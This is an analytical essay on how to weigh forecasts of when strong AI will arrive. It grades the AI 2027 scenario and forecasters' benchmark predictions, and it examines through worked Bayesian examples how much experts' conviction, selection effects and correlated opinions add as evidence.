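*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, presents a scenario that can be compared with events month by month. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a follow-up by the same authors, found that on quantitative measures, events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, a development that the scenario places a year after publication would take about 18 months.

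The figure depends a lot on how they averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so they averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. One of the graphs they originally published also contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 66% of the speed shown on that graph, but 104% of the speed their model had implied.

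*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) raised the group's estimate to 70–90%. The group had also dropped some old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 test scores. In one of those, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the change in the list. The group also acknowledged that the scenario was wrong about China, whose government does not seem to have consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026.

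*AI 2027* describes the course of events its authors thought most likely, but some of them had later medians. Lifland's median for an AI that codes better than the best humans was 2030, while the scenario has it in 2027. Progress slower than the scenario therefore doesn't show that the authors' own forecasts were too fast. More important for strong AI, every grade so far covers the early part of the scenario. No one can yet grade the part that made it famous, in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything.

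### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' expectations of AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Much of his evidence comes from LEAP, which he joined in August 2025.

Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher score than most of the panel predicted. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% a year early. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that length in April.

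These are large errors, but several things limit what we can infer from them.

Todd's comparison depends on which questions it includes, and it relies heavily on test scores, which rose quickly. When Open Philanthropy analysed an earlier AI tournament on Metaculus, it found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. A comparison based on the measures they overestimated might have shown that people expected too much. Todd says his own revenue forecast may prove too optimistic. His median for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, though he counts that forecast as within his confidence interval. He also says that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on economic output or employment by now.

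The outcomes also overlap, as they did in the 2022 tournament. Better reasoning models raise scores in both mathematics and programming, so missing both is closer to one error than two. Todd traces many of his errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also thought of scores as growing linearly rather than exponentially. If a score doubles each quarter, it goes from 2% to 32% in a year, but someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and adds two points a quarter will predict 10%.

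Also, the 18 months were a single period of fast progress. Someone who always assumes rapid progress would have forecast well in it even without special knowledge. To tell skill from a constant bias, we would also need forecasts from a slow period. The 2025 forecasts for SWE-bench Verified give a small hint of how those might turn out, since even these forecasters overestimated progress on it.

Another problem with Todd's ranking of company leaders is that they rarely answer the same questions as the panels. He suggests that people would have done well to assume that whatever leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. This could mean adding up to a year to a forecast or multiplying it by up to three. Both readings give the same range for a six-month forecast, but if leaders predict strong AI in two years, the first allows up to three years and the second up to six.

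Some of the leaders' predictions clearly failed. In an April 2024 interview, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, Altman wrote that AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. AI Forecast Ledger counts all three predictions as missed, though Altman's is a matter of judgement, since he said "may" and some companies did use agents widely. The site checks its verdicts with AI models and picks the most prominent predictions, so its overall score of one hit in five is weak evidence of how well leaders forecast in general.

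Of these three, only Musk's prediction was about strong AI. Anthropic has also made one, and its deadline is close. The company expected powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance, using a stricter definition written so that people could check it.

### From test scores to strong AI

Forecasters expected slower progress on benchmarks than occurred, and many people conclude that their forecasts for strong AI must also be too late. This follows only if higher benchmark scores bring strong AI as much closer as the forecasters assumed.

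Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster thought strong AI was 100 points away on an index of test scores. She expected the index to rise five points a year, so she predicted 2042. By 2026 it has risen ten points a year, or 40 points in all. If she was right about the distance, the remaining 60 points will take six years at the new speed, and she should now predict 2032. But suppose she also notices that systems with such high scores can do much less than she expected, and decides that the full distance was 200 points. Then the remaining 160 points will take 16 years, and her prediction is still 2042. The date stays the same because she had underestimated both the speed and the distance by a factor of two.

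There are good reasons to think the link holds at least in part. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, which suggests models are gaining some general ability and not just learning each test. Forecasters also underestimated some measures of practical use. LEAP participants mostly expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Skill at programming and machine-learning experiments also helps companies build better AI, so it could bring strong AI nearer even if it had little to do with most human work.

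However, tests favour tasks with clear goals and quick answers. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems give an AI good feedback and few things to handle at once, unlike real AI research on millions of lines of code. Companies also train their models to do well on popular tests, so scores can rise faster than the ability the tests are meant to measure. AI has not had a large effect on employment or economic output, which could mean that strong AI is further away than the scores suggest, or that firms are slow to adopt AI.

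People who follow the subject closely disagree more about how good a guide benchmarks are to strong AI than about the scores themselves. Erdil and Lifland have very different timelines largely because Erdil considers benchmarks a weaker guide than Lifland does. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. The growth in AI revenue is the best evidence against his claim about usefulness. The 2022 tournament doesn't help settle this disagreement, because participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-range risks.

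The record is more directly relevant to very low probabilities. The superforecasters whose median chance of AGI by 2030 was 1% also gave 2.3% to the olympiad result, which happened. This one surprise is a reason not to rely fully on their low estimates, though it doesn't prove that they are too low. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the right figure for AGI was 10%, and an 80% chance that it was 1%, should use 2.8%, nearly three times the superforecasters' estimate.

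## What conviction adds to the evidence

Forecasters who state probabilities can at least find out later how well they did. Public debate about strong AI relies more on a different kind of evidence, the certainty of people who believe it is close.

Suppose a plumber tells you that your boiler won't last the winter. When you press her, she puts the chance of a breakdown at 70%, then shows you a crack in the heat exchanger. You now have her conviction, her probability and her reason. You can ask another plumber about the crack, and you can score the 70% along with her other forecasts. Her conviction shows only that she believes what she says, but that is still evidence about the boiler if plumbers are convinced more often about boilers that are going to fail than about boilers that aren't.

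For strong AI, we therefore need to know how much more likely experts are to be convinced it is near if it is near than if it is far off. Suppose there is a 90% chance that most leaders of AI companies would be convinced by now if strong AI is less than ten years away, and a 60% chance if it is further off. The 60% is high because people who start such companies usually believe in strong AI already, and several years of fast progress would impress them even if that progress were about to stall. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises a 20% probability of strong AI within ten years to 27%.

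That is a small increase, but the leaders' opinion still matters. On the same figures, they would have a 10% chance of being unconvinced if strong AI were near and a 40% chance if it were far off. Their doubt would cut the odds to a quarter of what they were, and the probability would fall from 20% to about 6%.

Most disputes about expert conviction are about the 60% figure, the probability that the leaders would be this convinced even if strong AI were fifty years away. If they would be just as convinced then as they would be if it were near, the figure should be 90%, and their conviction adds no evidence. If the figure should be 30%, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the probability of near-term strong AI rises to 43%.

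### Who is convinced, and of what

Amodei made his best-known dated claim at Davos in early 2025, when he said that by 2026 or 2027 there would be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*). He is more alarmed in his recent essays but less specific about strong AI. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He hoped that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. In November, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain". These later statements suggest that he expects something drastic soon, but they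 don't include a date for when AI will surpass people in every domain.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026) that internal results gave him a "strong expectation that this speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI designs better AI. He expects further jumps in ability "in the next few years" but gives no date for strong AI. His warning doesn't depend on such a date, since he thinks AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability.

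In May 2026 Hassabis told Google's developer conference that AGI was "now on the horizon" and that people would come to see this period as "the foothills of singularity", according to NDTV. Afterwards he estimated that AGI would arrive in 2029 or 2030.

The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw about a 30% chance by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement. He doesn't seem to think that such an AI would transform the world at once. In a post that Conitzer quotes, Clark and his colleague Favaro say that recursive improvement alone "does not suggest an immediate change" in industry, society or markets. They expect slower processes, such as the decades it takes to learn what a drug does in long use, to limit how fast things change for most people.

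Two joint documents from 2026 also show that many prominent people take fast progress seriously, but neither is a joint forecast of strong AI. The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* concerns how fast companies should develop AI and gives no date. Someone who thinks strong AI has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years could sign it without contradiction. In September, Hinton, Pachocki, Clark, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others published a paper. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, it has more than 20 authors and cites tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

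Their critics also make narrower claims than the headlines suggest. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026, but he thinks other methods could work. In the same month Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. Most people who expect AGI in 2029 would agree that it wasn't. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. This made him a sceptic among people who expected it in two or three years, but anyone who accepts his estimate should also accept that strong AI within twenty years is a live possibility.

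Gizmodo also presents Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, as a doubter because he called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd". But a person can think a pursuit is absurd because it might succeed. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce seems to be a clearer example of a doubter, since he described the excitement about AGI as "hypnosis".

### What belief costs and what it pays

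People who run AI companies gain when others believe strong AI is near, because the belief attracts investors and staff. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft of its share prospectus when Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some readers took the essay as a marketing ploy, although he chose to take Amodei's worries at face value.

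A company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the product is powerful, although Conitzer doubts that any company would build its marketing on how much damage its product could do. A general slowdown could also benefit the leading companies, and China's Global Times dismissed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to protect American dominance. As evidence of good faith, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission, but this is hard for an outsider to weigh because nobody knows what the company would have earned otherwise.

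Jacob Coxon's case is easier to assess. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic, where he worked on the initial training of models, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and staff must stay for six before they own any of their promised shares, as he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He therefore gave up shares he would have owned after two more months. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but his accusation is unlikely to raise their value.

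Coxon also wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030 or so. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he added that many executives use milder words in public than in private. If he is right, their public statements understate what they believe, contrary to the usual suspicion that they exaggerate. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet, an admission unlikely to help its marketing.

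We can estimate how much this sincerity adds to the evidence. Suppose that half of all executives would say strong AI was near regardless of what they believed. The other half are sincere and say so only if they are convinced, with the same chances as before of being convinced, 90% if it is near and 60% if it is far off. A listener who can't tell the two kinds apart has a 95% chance of hearing the claim if strong AI is near and an 80% chance if it is far off. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which raises a 20% probability to 23%. If the listener then learns that the speaker is sincere, the ratio returns to 1.5 and the probability rises to 27%. Further evidence of sincerity can't raise it above that, because a sincere person can still be wrong.

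Coxon's resignation is also better evidence about AI's danger than about when strong AI will arrive. He wrote that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, and a 10% chance of that would be reason enough to leave. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety but was concerned about what competition would do to it later. Someone could share that concern and still think strong AI will probably take fifteen years.

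Money can also affect what people sincerely believe. Someone whose savings depend on rapid progress may find the arguments for it more persuasive as a result. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers of a recorded interview to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he wasn't thinking of his pay, but it isn't evidence of the same for the colleagues who stayed.

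The critics have incentives too. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, develops an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors lose faith in them. Critics who become famous for doubting AI would lose something by changing their minds.

### Who joins and who stays

Even if pay influenced nobody's beliefs, AI companies would contain an unusual number of believers in strong AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says he works on it partly because he thinks people will inevitably build it. A researcher who thought it impossible would be unlikely to take the job. Selection also affects who stays. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risks.

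Suppose that, of 20,000 AI researchers, 8,000 would be convinced that strong AI is near if it were near, and 2,000 would be if it were far off. A company with 1,000 jobs that appeal only to believers could fill every one of them in either case. A visitor who finds the whole staff convinced therefore learns nothing about when strong AI will arrive, because that finding is equally likely either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). To learn something, the visitor would need to know what share of all 20,000 researchers are convinced.

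AI companies now recruit believers in AGI from other fields. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim describes economists and philosophers who took AGI seriously leaving universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor in these subjects. The chance to see unreleased systems may attract these academics even more than the pay.

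Hiring can widen the difference in opinion between AI companies and academia without anyone changing their mind. If 20 of 100 academic economists think strong AI is near, and AI companies hire ten of those 20, the share of academic economists who hold that view falls from 20% to 11%. The companies, meanwhile, have ten more convinced economists to quote. A journalist who compared the two groups would report a widening gap.

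*From Inside AI*, an interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research, shows how selection affects which testimony gets collected. In it, 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discuss superintelligence. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that they aren't representative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety team members are over-represented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews but published only 12 at the time of the report, and only one of the 12 interviewees had worked at Anthropic.

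The interviewees don't all hold extreme views, though. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Nanda put it at 10% or more. In the December 2024 ESPAI, the median answer to a question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was also 10%, and a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more. Nanda's minimum is close to the typical view among published researchers, while Irving's estimate is well above it. Both figures are about extinction, so we can infer little from them about when either man expects strong AI.

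Selection explains why a company has many believers better than it explains why people change their minds after they arrive. Axios reported in November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. The report had more than two dozen sources, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). The employees presumably thought differently when they took their jobs, and they have used models that the public hasn't seen. A change of mind like this is better evidence than a belief someone held before being hired. But it is evidence about whether the models are safe to release, and a model can be too dangerous to release while being far from strong AI.

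METR's staff are a stronger case, since they hadn't expected to find a substantial speed-up at Anthropic but reported one after looking at its data. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". He had worried about the subject for at least ten years, so the change in his timing is the informative part.

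### How many opinions a crowd contains

People who work together read the same documents and discuss them over lunch, so a thousand convinced employees are not a thousand separate pieces of evidence. A formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how many they are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Here n is the number of people, and the correlation measures how similar their errors tend to be. At 0, knowing one person's error doesn't help you predict anyone else's, and at 1, they all make the same error.

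The formula for the effective number is based on how much averaging reduces error. Suppose each person's estimate has a random error with variance V, a standard measure of the size of errors. If the errors are independent, the average of n estimates has variance V/n, because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel. If every pair of errors has the same correlation, the average has variance V × (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)/n, because the shared part of the error never cancels. The effective number is the number of independent people whose average would be equally accurate.

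For 1,000 people with a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.2), which is about five.

| People | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, a group of any size provides no more information than 1/0.2, or five, independent people, so going from 100 people to 1,000 adds almost nothing. One person whose errors were unrelated to the group's would add about a fifth as much information as the entire thousand provides. This is a good reason to look for a competent person outside the group instead of more signatures from inside it.

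Nobody has measured how correlated AI experts' errors are, and doing so would be hard before strong AI arrives, because until then we don't know how wrong anyone is. We also can't infer the correlation from how much the experts agree. A thousand people who have each checked a sum will give the same answer, even if their errors are uncorrelated. The formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of asking many people, but the 0.2 is only an illustration.

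Some of the links between convinced experts are visible. When Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, he linked to Pachocki's essay as support. A reader who treats the two essays as separate testimony about OpenAI counts Pachocki's testimony twice. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that there was wide consensus that AGI would come sooner rather than later, and that he and Hassabis often discuss the subject. Hassabis has probably influenced his opinion a good deal.

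In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers the extreme case of a follower who believes whatever a certain expert says, right or wrong. Once you know what the expert thinks, the follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence, and neither does the agreement of a million others like him. Goldman concluded that additional believers add evidence only when they have some independent ability to tell true claims from false ones.

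Most colleagues aren't followers of this kind. Suppose an engineer hears her chief scientist's claim and tests it against her own work. She would agree 90% of the time if the claim were true and 45% of the time if it were false. Her agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 2, even though she got the idea from him. A follower may also have chosen the expert carefully after comparing several, and then the follower's loyalty is some evidence of the expert's reliability.

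The companies also keep many results secret from one another, so if OpenAI and Anthropic have each seen AI speed up their own research, those are two observations. They are not fully independent, because the companies use similar methods and people move between them. Coxon, for example, worked on training models at both within three years.

Pachocki's essay bases its expectation on internal results, so outsiders could learn something from it that they couldn't from any public test score, but they can't see how well those results support it. According to figures that OpenAI released with the essay, its agents needed a person to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and high-level research planning made up only a tiny share of the work researchers gave them (Fortune, 2026). Someone who had only the published figures would probably be less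 sure than Pachocki, who may have seen better results or may be reading more into similar ones.

### Pressure in both directions

Academics may have reasons to sound too cautious, just as experts at AI companies may have reasons to sound too confident. Conitzer, himself an academic, traces this caution to the AI winters. Earlier researchers had damaged the field's reputation by promising far more than they could deliver, so their successors learned to present rigorous results and avoid talking about the future.

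He remembers a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, where most of the guests were academics, futurists and people from the technology industry. A woman sat down beside him and began by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. Academics at the time disliked such speculation. In November 2026 he said they were still a bit more cautious than others, although systems can already do so much that less speculation is needed.

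He also describes researchers who say, when asked, that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but who otherwise seem to live as before. William James measured belief by willingness to act, so he would have doubted that the hypothesis was live for them. Their statements deserve less weight than those of someone like Coxon, if only because people can agree with a prediction at a conference without giving anything up.

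Jessica Taylor described the opposite pressure in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). Taylor, who had worked at a research institute concerned with advanced AI, discussed an organisation that claimed AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. It said many of its reasons were secret because publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. Taylor argued that claims like this deserve suspicion, because short timelines bring money and recruits to the people who announce them, and doubters in the same social circle have little to gain by speaking up. Despite the title, she criticised the incentives around a whole community more than deliberate fraud.

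Anthropic gave a similar reason for secrecy in 2026, when it withheld much of METR's evidence to avoid giving others a roadmap. METR, however, had seen the evidence and published its own conclusion, whereas the listeners in Taylor's example had only the organisation's word. Events since 2019 have also supported short timelines more than she might have expected. But her argument was that people would hear confident claims of this kind whether or not strong AI was near, which is another reason for a high second figure in the likelihood ratio.

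The two pressures don't cancel out, because they affect different people. An average of forecasts from cautious academics and confident executives could be too early or too late, depending on how many of each it includes. A listener can learn more by giving extra weight to people who speak against the pressure on them. Suppose a cautious academic has a 30% chance of announcing that strong AI is near if it is, and a 10% chance if it isn't. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 3, twice that of the company leaders' conviction, even though academics make such announcements much less often. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who says that the systems are nowhere near strong AI deserves more attention than a rival who says the same.

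### When convinced experts disagree

Laypeople can usually trust experts who agree. The commentator Richard Hanania points out that this is little help with AI, because experts in a 2022 survey put the chance of extinction by 2100 anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. Experts disagree almost as widely about when strong AI will arrive. Choosing the most impressive expert is difficult too, because Hinton and LeCun disagree with each other and won the same prize for related work.

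Asking experts for their reasons is more useful than asking how convinced they are. Laypeople often can't judge a technical argument directly, but Goldman noted that they can sometimes see which side answers the other's objections. One objection to short timelines is that AI companies are running out of original training data. According to NDTV, Elon Musk said in early 2025 that AI had used up the sum of human knowledge in 2024. If he was right, the improvements of 2025 and 2026 came after the data ran out, and anyone who still raises the objection should explain how. A defender of short timelines can answer that models now learn from their own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. A layperson can follow that reply and see that it doesn't cover work that no computer can check.

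In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives a reason that outsiders can partly test. He writes that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Programmers elsewhere can say whether they have seen something similar. They can't test Pachocki's internal results this way, so his claim depends more on his reliability.

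Forecasters' reliability has to be judged from their track records, and both camps have had misses. Amodei's forecast about code failed, and Marcus dismissed the kind of mathematical result that OpenAI later announced. A single miss is weak evidence about anyone's reliability, so a layperson would do better to look for someone who has written down many forecasts with probabilities. Very few of the famous people on either side have done this.

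The most revealing question for an expert is what would change their mind. If they would have been equally convinced after a year of failures, their conviction has a likelihood ratio of 1. Karpathy volunteered an unusually helpful answer when he listed what agents still lacked, including the ability to use a computer well and to keep learning from experience. He should expect AGI somewhat sooner than he did if agents can now use computers about as well as an office worker, but an important part of his case still holds if they can't remember what someone taught them a week ago.

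Amodei said in September 2026 that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet by infecting machines across it. By September 2027, independent testers should be able to say whether models have anything like that ability. If the models don't, he ought to become less confident about the pace of progress. LeCun could name a language model achievement that would make him reconsider, and a layperson should be wary if LeCun can't think of one.

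Sometimes a policy decision doesn't depend on which expert is right. A commenter on Hanania's post argued that a 2% chance of human extinction calls for much the same policies as a 17% chance. Similarly, if the ministry's contingency plan is worth buying above a 5% chance of strong AI within ten years, then one expert's estimate of 10% and another's of 70% both justify it. Their disagreement would matter if the ministry were considering rebuilding its whole workforce, which would be justified only if the chance were above 50%.

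## Combining the evidence without counting it twice

The AI companies' revenue, the Navier–Stokes proof and the conviction of people like Pachocki are connected, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. Research breakthroughs produce better models, customers pay for better models, and experts become convinced partly by watching both. Convinced investors then pay for the computing power behind the next breakthrough.

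### What happened between 2022 and 2023

The largest change in the ESPAI results shows how hard it is to separate these influences. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the 50% date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years. AI Impacts collected the 2022 answers between 12 June and 3 August, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the 2023 answers almost a year after the release.

80,000 Hours takes the 13-year fall to mean that ChatGPT surprised researchers as much as it did everyone else. If so, someone who cites ChatGPT as a breakthrough, its subscriptions as commercial growth and the fall as expert opinion is counting one event three times.

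The timing suggests this cause but doesn't prove it. Grace and colleagues list other events of that year, including the release of Google's Bard and Anthropic's first Claude models, two widely signed public letters about AI safety, and governments' first steps towards regulation. A researcher might have chosen an earlier date after using a chatbot, or after seeing respected colleagues' names on a letter. In the second case, the survey would partly have measured researchers' reactions to each other.

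If researchers had just learned that machines could do more than they thought, their forecasts for specific tasks should have moved a good deal too. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, and the average shift was one year. The general forecast moved by 13 years. Distant dates have more room to move, but with a gap this large, the change in the general forecast looks partly like a change of mood.

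The 2019 survey by Zhang and her co-authors had roughly the opposite result. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives 2034 as the 50% date for an AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey, while the date for human-level machines hardly moved. The paper suggests that advances in language models may explain the earlier bestseller date. This change is more convincing as a response to evidence, because the forecast that moved was about the skill that had improved.

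To prove that ChatGPT caused the later shift, we would need to know what the same researchers would have said without it. Surveying the same people again and asking why they had changed their minds would bring us closer to proof. The 2019 survey included 49 people whose answers could be matched to their 2016 answers, but ESPAI recruits a new sample each time.

### The same evidence, counted two ways

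Suppose someone gives strong AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 1 to 4. They then learn of a research breakthrough, a burst of commercial growth and spreading conviction among experts, and judge that each has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the three ratios gives 27, so the odds become 27 to 4 and the probability rises to 87%.

That multiplication is valid only if the items are independent once we know whether strong AI is near. In other words, among worlds where strong AI is near, growth must be no more common after a breakthrough than without one, and the same must hold among worlds where it is far off. Here is an invented case in which that fails:

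| Chance of | If strong AI is near | If it is far off |
|---|---|---|
| A breakthrough | 60% | 20% |
| Growth, after a breakthrough | 75% | 65% |
| Conviction, after a breakthrough | 90% | 80% |
| Growth, without a breakthrough | 3% | 3% |
| Conviction, without a breakthrough | 3% | 3% |

Someone who hears only that experts are convinced should still use a ratio of 3. If strong AI is near, the chance that experts are convinced is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.03, or 55.2%. If it is far off, the chance is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.03, or 18.4%, which is a third as much. The same calculation for growth gives 46.2% and 15.4%, so someone who hears only about growth should also use a ratio of 3.

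But someone who already knows about the breakthrough should use the second and third rows of the table. The ratio for growth is then 75/65, about 1.15, and the ratio for conviction is 90/80, about 1.13. Together they multiply the odds by only 1.3. The combined ratio is 3 × 1.3 = 3.9, so the odds become 3.9 to 4, and the probability is 49%.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. With more modest ratios the error is smaller but still matters. Ratios of 2 for growth, 2 for breakthroughs and 1.5 for conviction multiply to 6, which would raise a probability of 20% to 60%. If one item keeps its full ratio of 2 and the other two together contribute a further factor of 1.3, the probability rises only to 39%.

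The evidence can be counted in any order, as long as each new item is weighed by how much more likely it is if strong AI is near than if it isn't, *given everything already counted*. A person who heard about the conviction first would give it the full 3, and would then give the breakthrough and the growth 1.3 between them.

The chance of experts staying unconvinced after the breakthrough was 10% if strong AI is near and 20% if it is far off. Their doubt would therefore have halved the odds that strong AI is near, leaving the probability at only 27% even after counting the breakthrough. Expert conviction counts for more when the public evidence doesn't explain it. This is partly why METR's finding at Anthropic, which rests on internal data, deserves separate weight.

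### When the evidence replaces the expert

In the example, the breakthrough accounted for most of what the experts' conviction could show. When one piece of information accounts for everything another could show, philosophers say that it screens the other off. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, explains the idea with a detective. A suspect's fingerprints at the scene are evidence of her guilt because they suggest that she was there. If the detective already knows that she was there when the crime took place, that knowledge screens off the fingerprints, and they make no further difference.

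An expert's opinion is like the fingerprints. A researcher's belief that strong AI is near suggests that good evidence for it exists. But if you have all the researcher's evidence and can weigh it equally well, the belief adds no further evidence. For example, if Pachocki had seen only the figures that OpenAI published about its agents, and you understood them as well as he did, you could ignore his "strong expectation" and work from the figures.

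So a reader who finds METR's report persuasive shouldn't raise their estimate again on learning that safety researchers found it persuasive too. Weatherson describes a similar mistake that a person can make alone. Someone who reaches a judgement from some evidence, and then treats having reached it as further support, has counted the evidence twice.

People who can't follow the technical evidence may want to let the expert's judgement stand in for everything the expert knows. This is often sensible, but it is hard to turn into a strict rule. *A puzzle about experts, evidential screening-off and conditionalization* shows that some very unintuitive conclusions follow if an expert's degree of belief always screens off facts the expert already knows. According to the same paper, rejecting the rule means giving up either deference to experts or the standard Bayesian way of updating on evidence.

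Outsiders rarely meet the conditions for ignoring the experts on strong AI. People at AI companies have used unreleased models and know about failed experiments that were never announced. They also have practical judgement that is hard to write down and that an outsider would not gain just by seeing the same data. For example, an engineer who has watched hundreds of training runs may have a sense of which faults disappear with more computing power.

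Independent evaluators can reduce the first gap more easily than the second. They can examine unreleased models and internal records, then publish their findings or at least their conclusion. Suppose an evaluator would confirm a company's claim about its progress 90% of the time if it were true and 30% if it were false. Confirmation then triples the odds that the claim is true. A second evaluator who used the same data and methods would repeat many of the first one's errors, so its confirmation might multiply the odds by only 1.5. Confirmation from an evaluator with its own tests would raise them more.

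An evaluator's conclusion is still an opinion, though, if the evidence stays secret, as much of METR's evidence on Anthropic has.

### Three views of what expert forecasts are worth

Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, wrote in *A summary of AI surveys* (2015) that predictions of human-level AI seemed overwhelmingly likely to be inaccurate and biased. She still defended using them, writing that "The bar for ridicule is well before the bar for being uninformative." A biased forecast can be informative in the same way that a bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy still shows whether its owner has gained weight.

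Her best argument is that nobody can avoid guessing. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she points out that a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already relying on a guess about the future. The guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. She would treat the forecasts as rough estimates, and as a reason for more careful analysis before anyone acts on the exact numbers.

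But we can correct a scale only if we know the size of its error. Researchers in the same 2024 survey gave dates 56 years apart for two nearly identical events, and nobody knows which date is closer to the truth. Agreement between surveys doesn't help much either. In 2015, Grace noticed that almost all surveys that asked for a range put the 50% date between 2040 and 2050, but she attributed this mostly to people talking to each other and hearing the same famous predictions. Her argument therefore works better for changes in the forecasts than for the dates themselves, because a constant bias doesn't hide a change.

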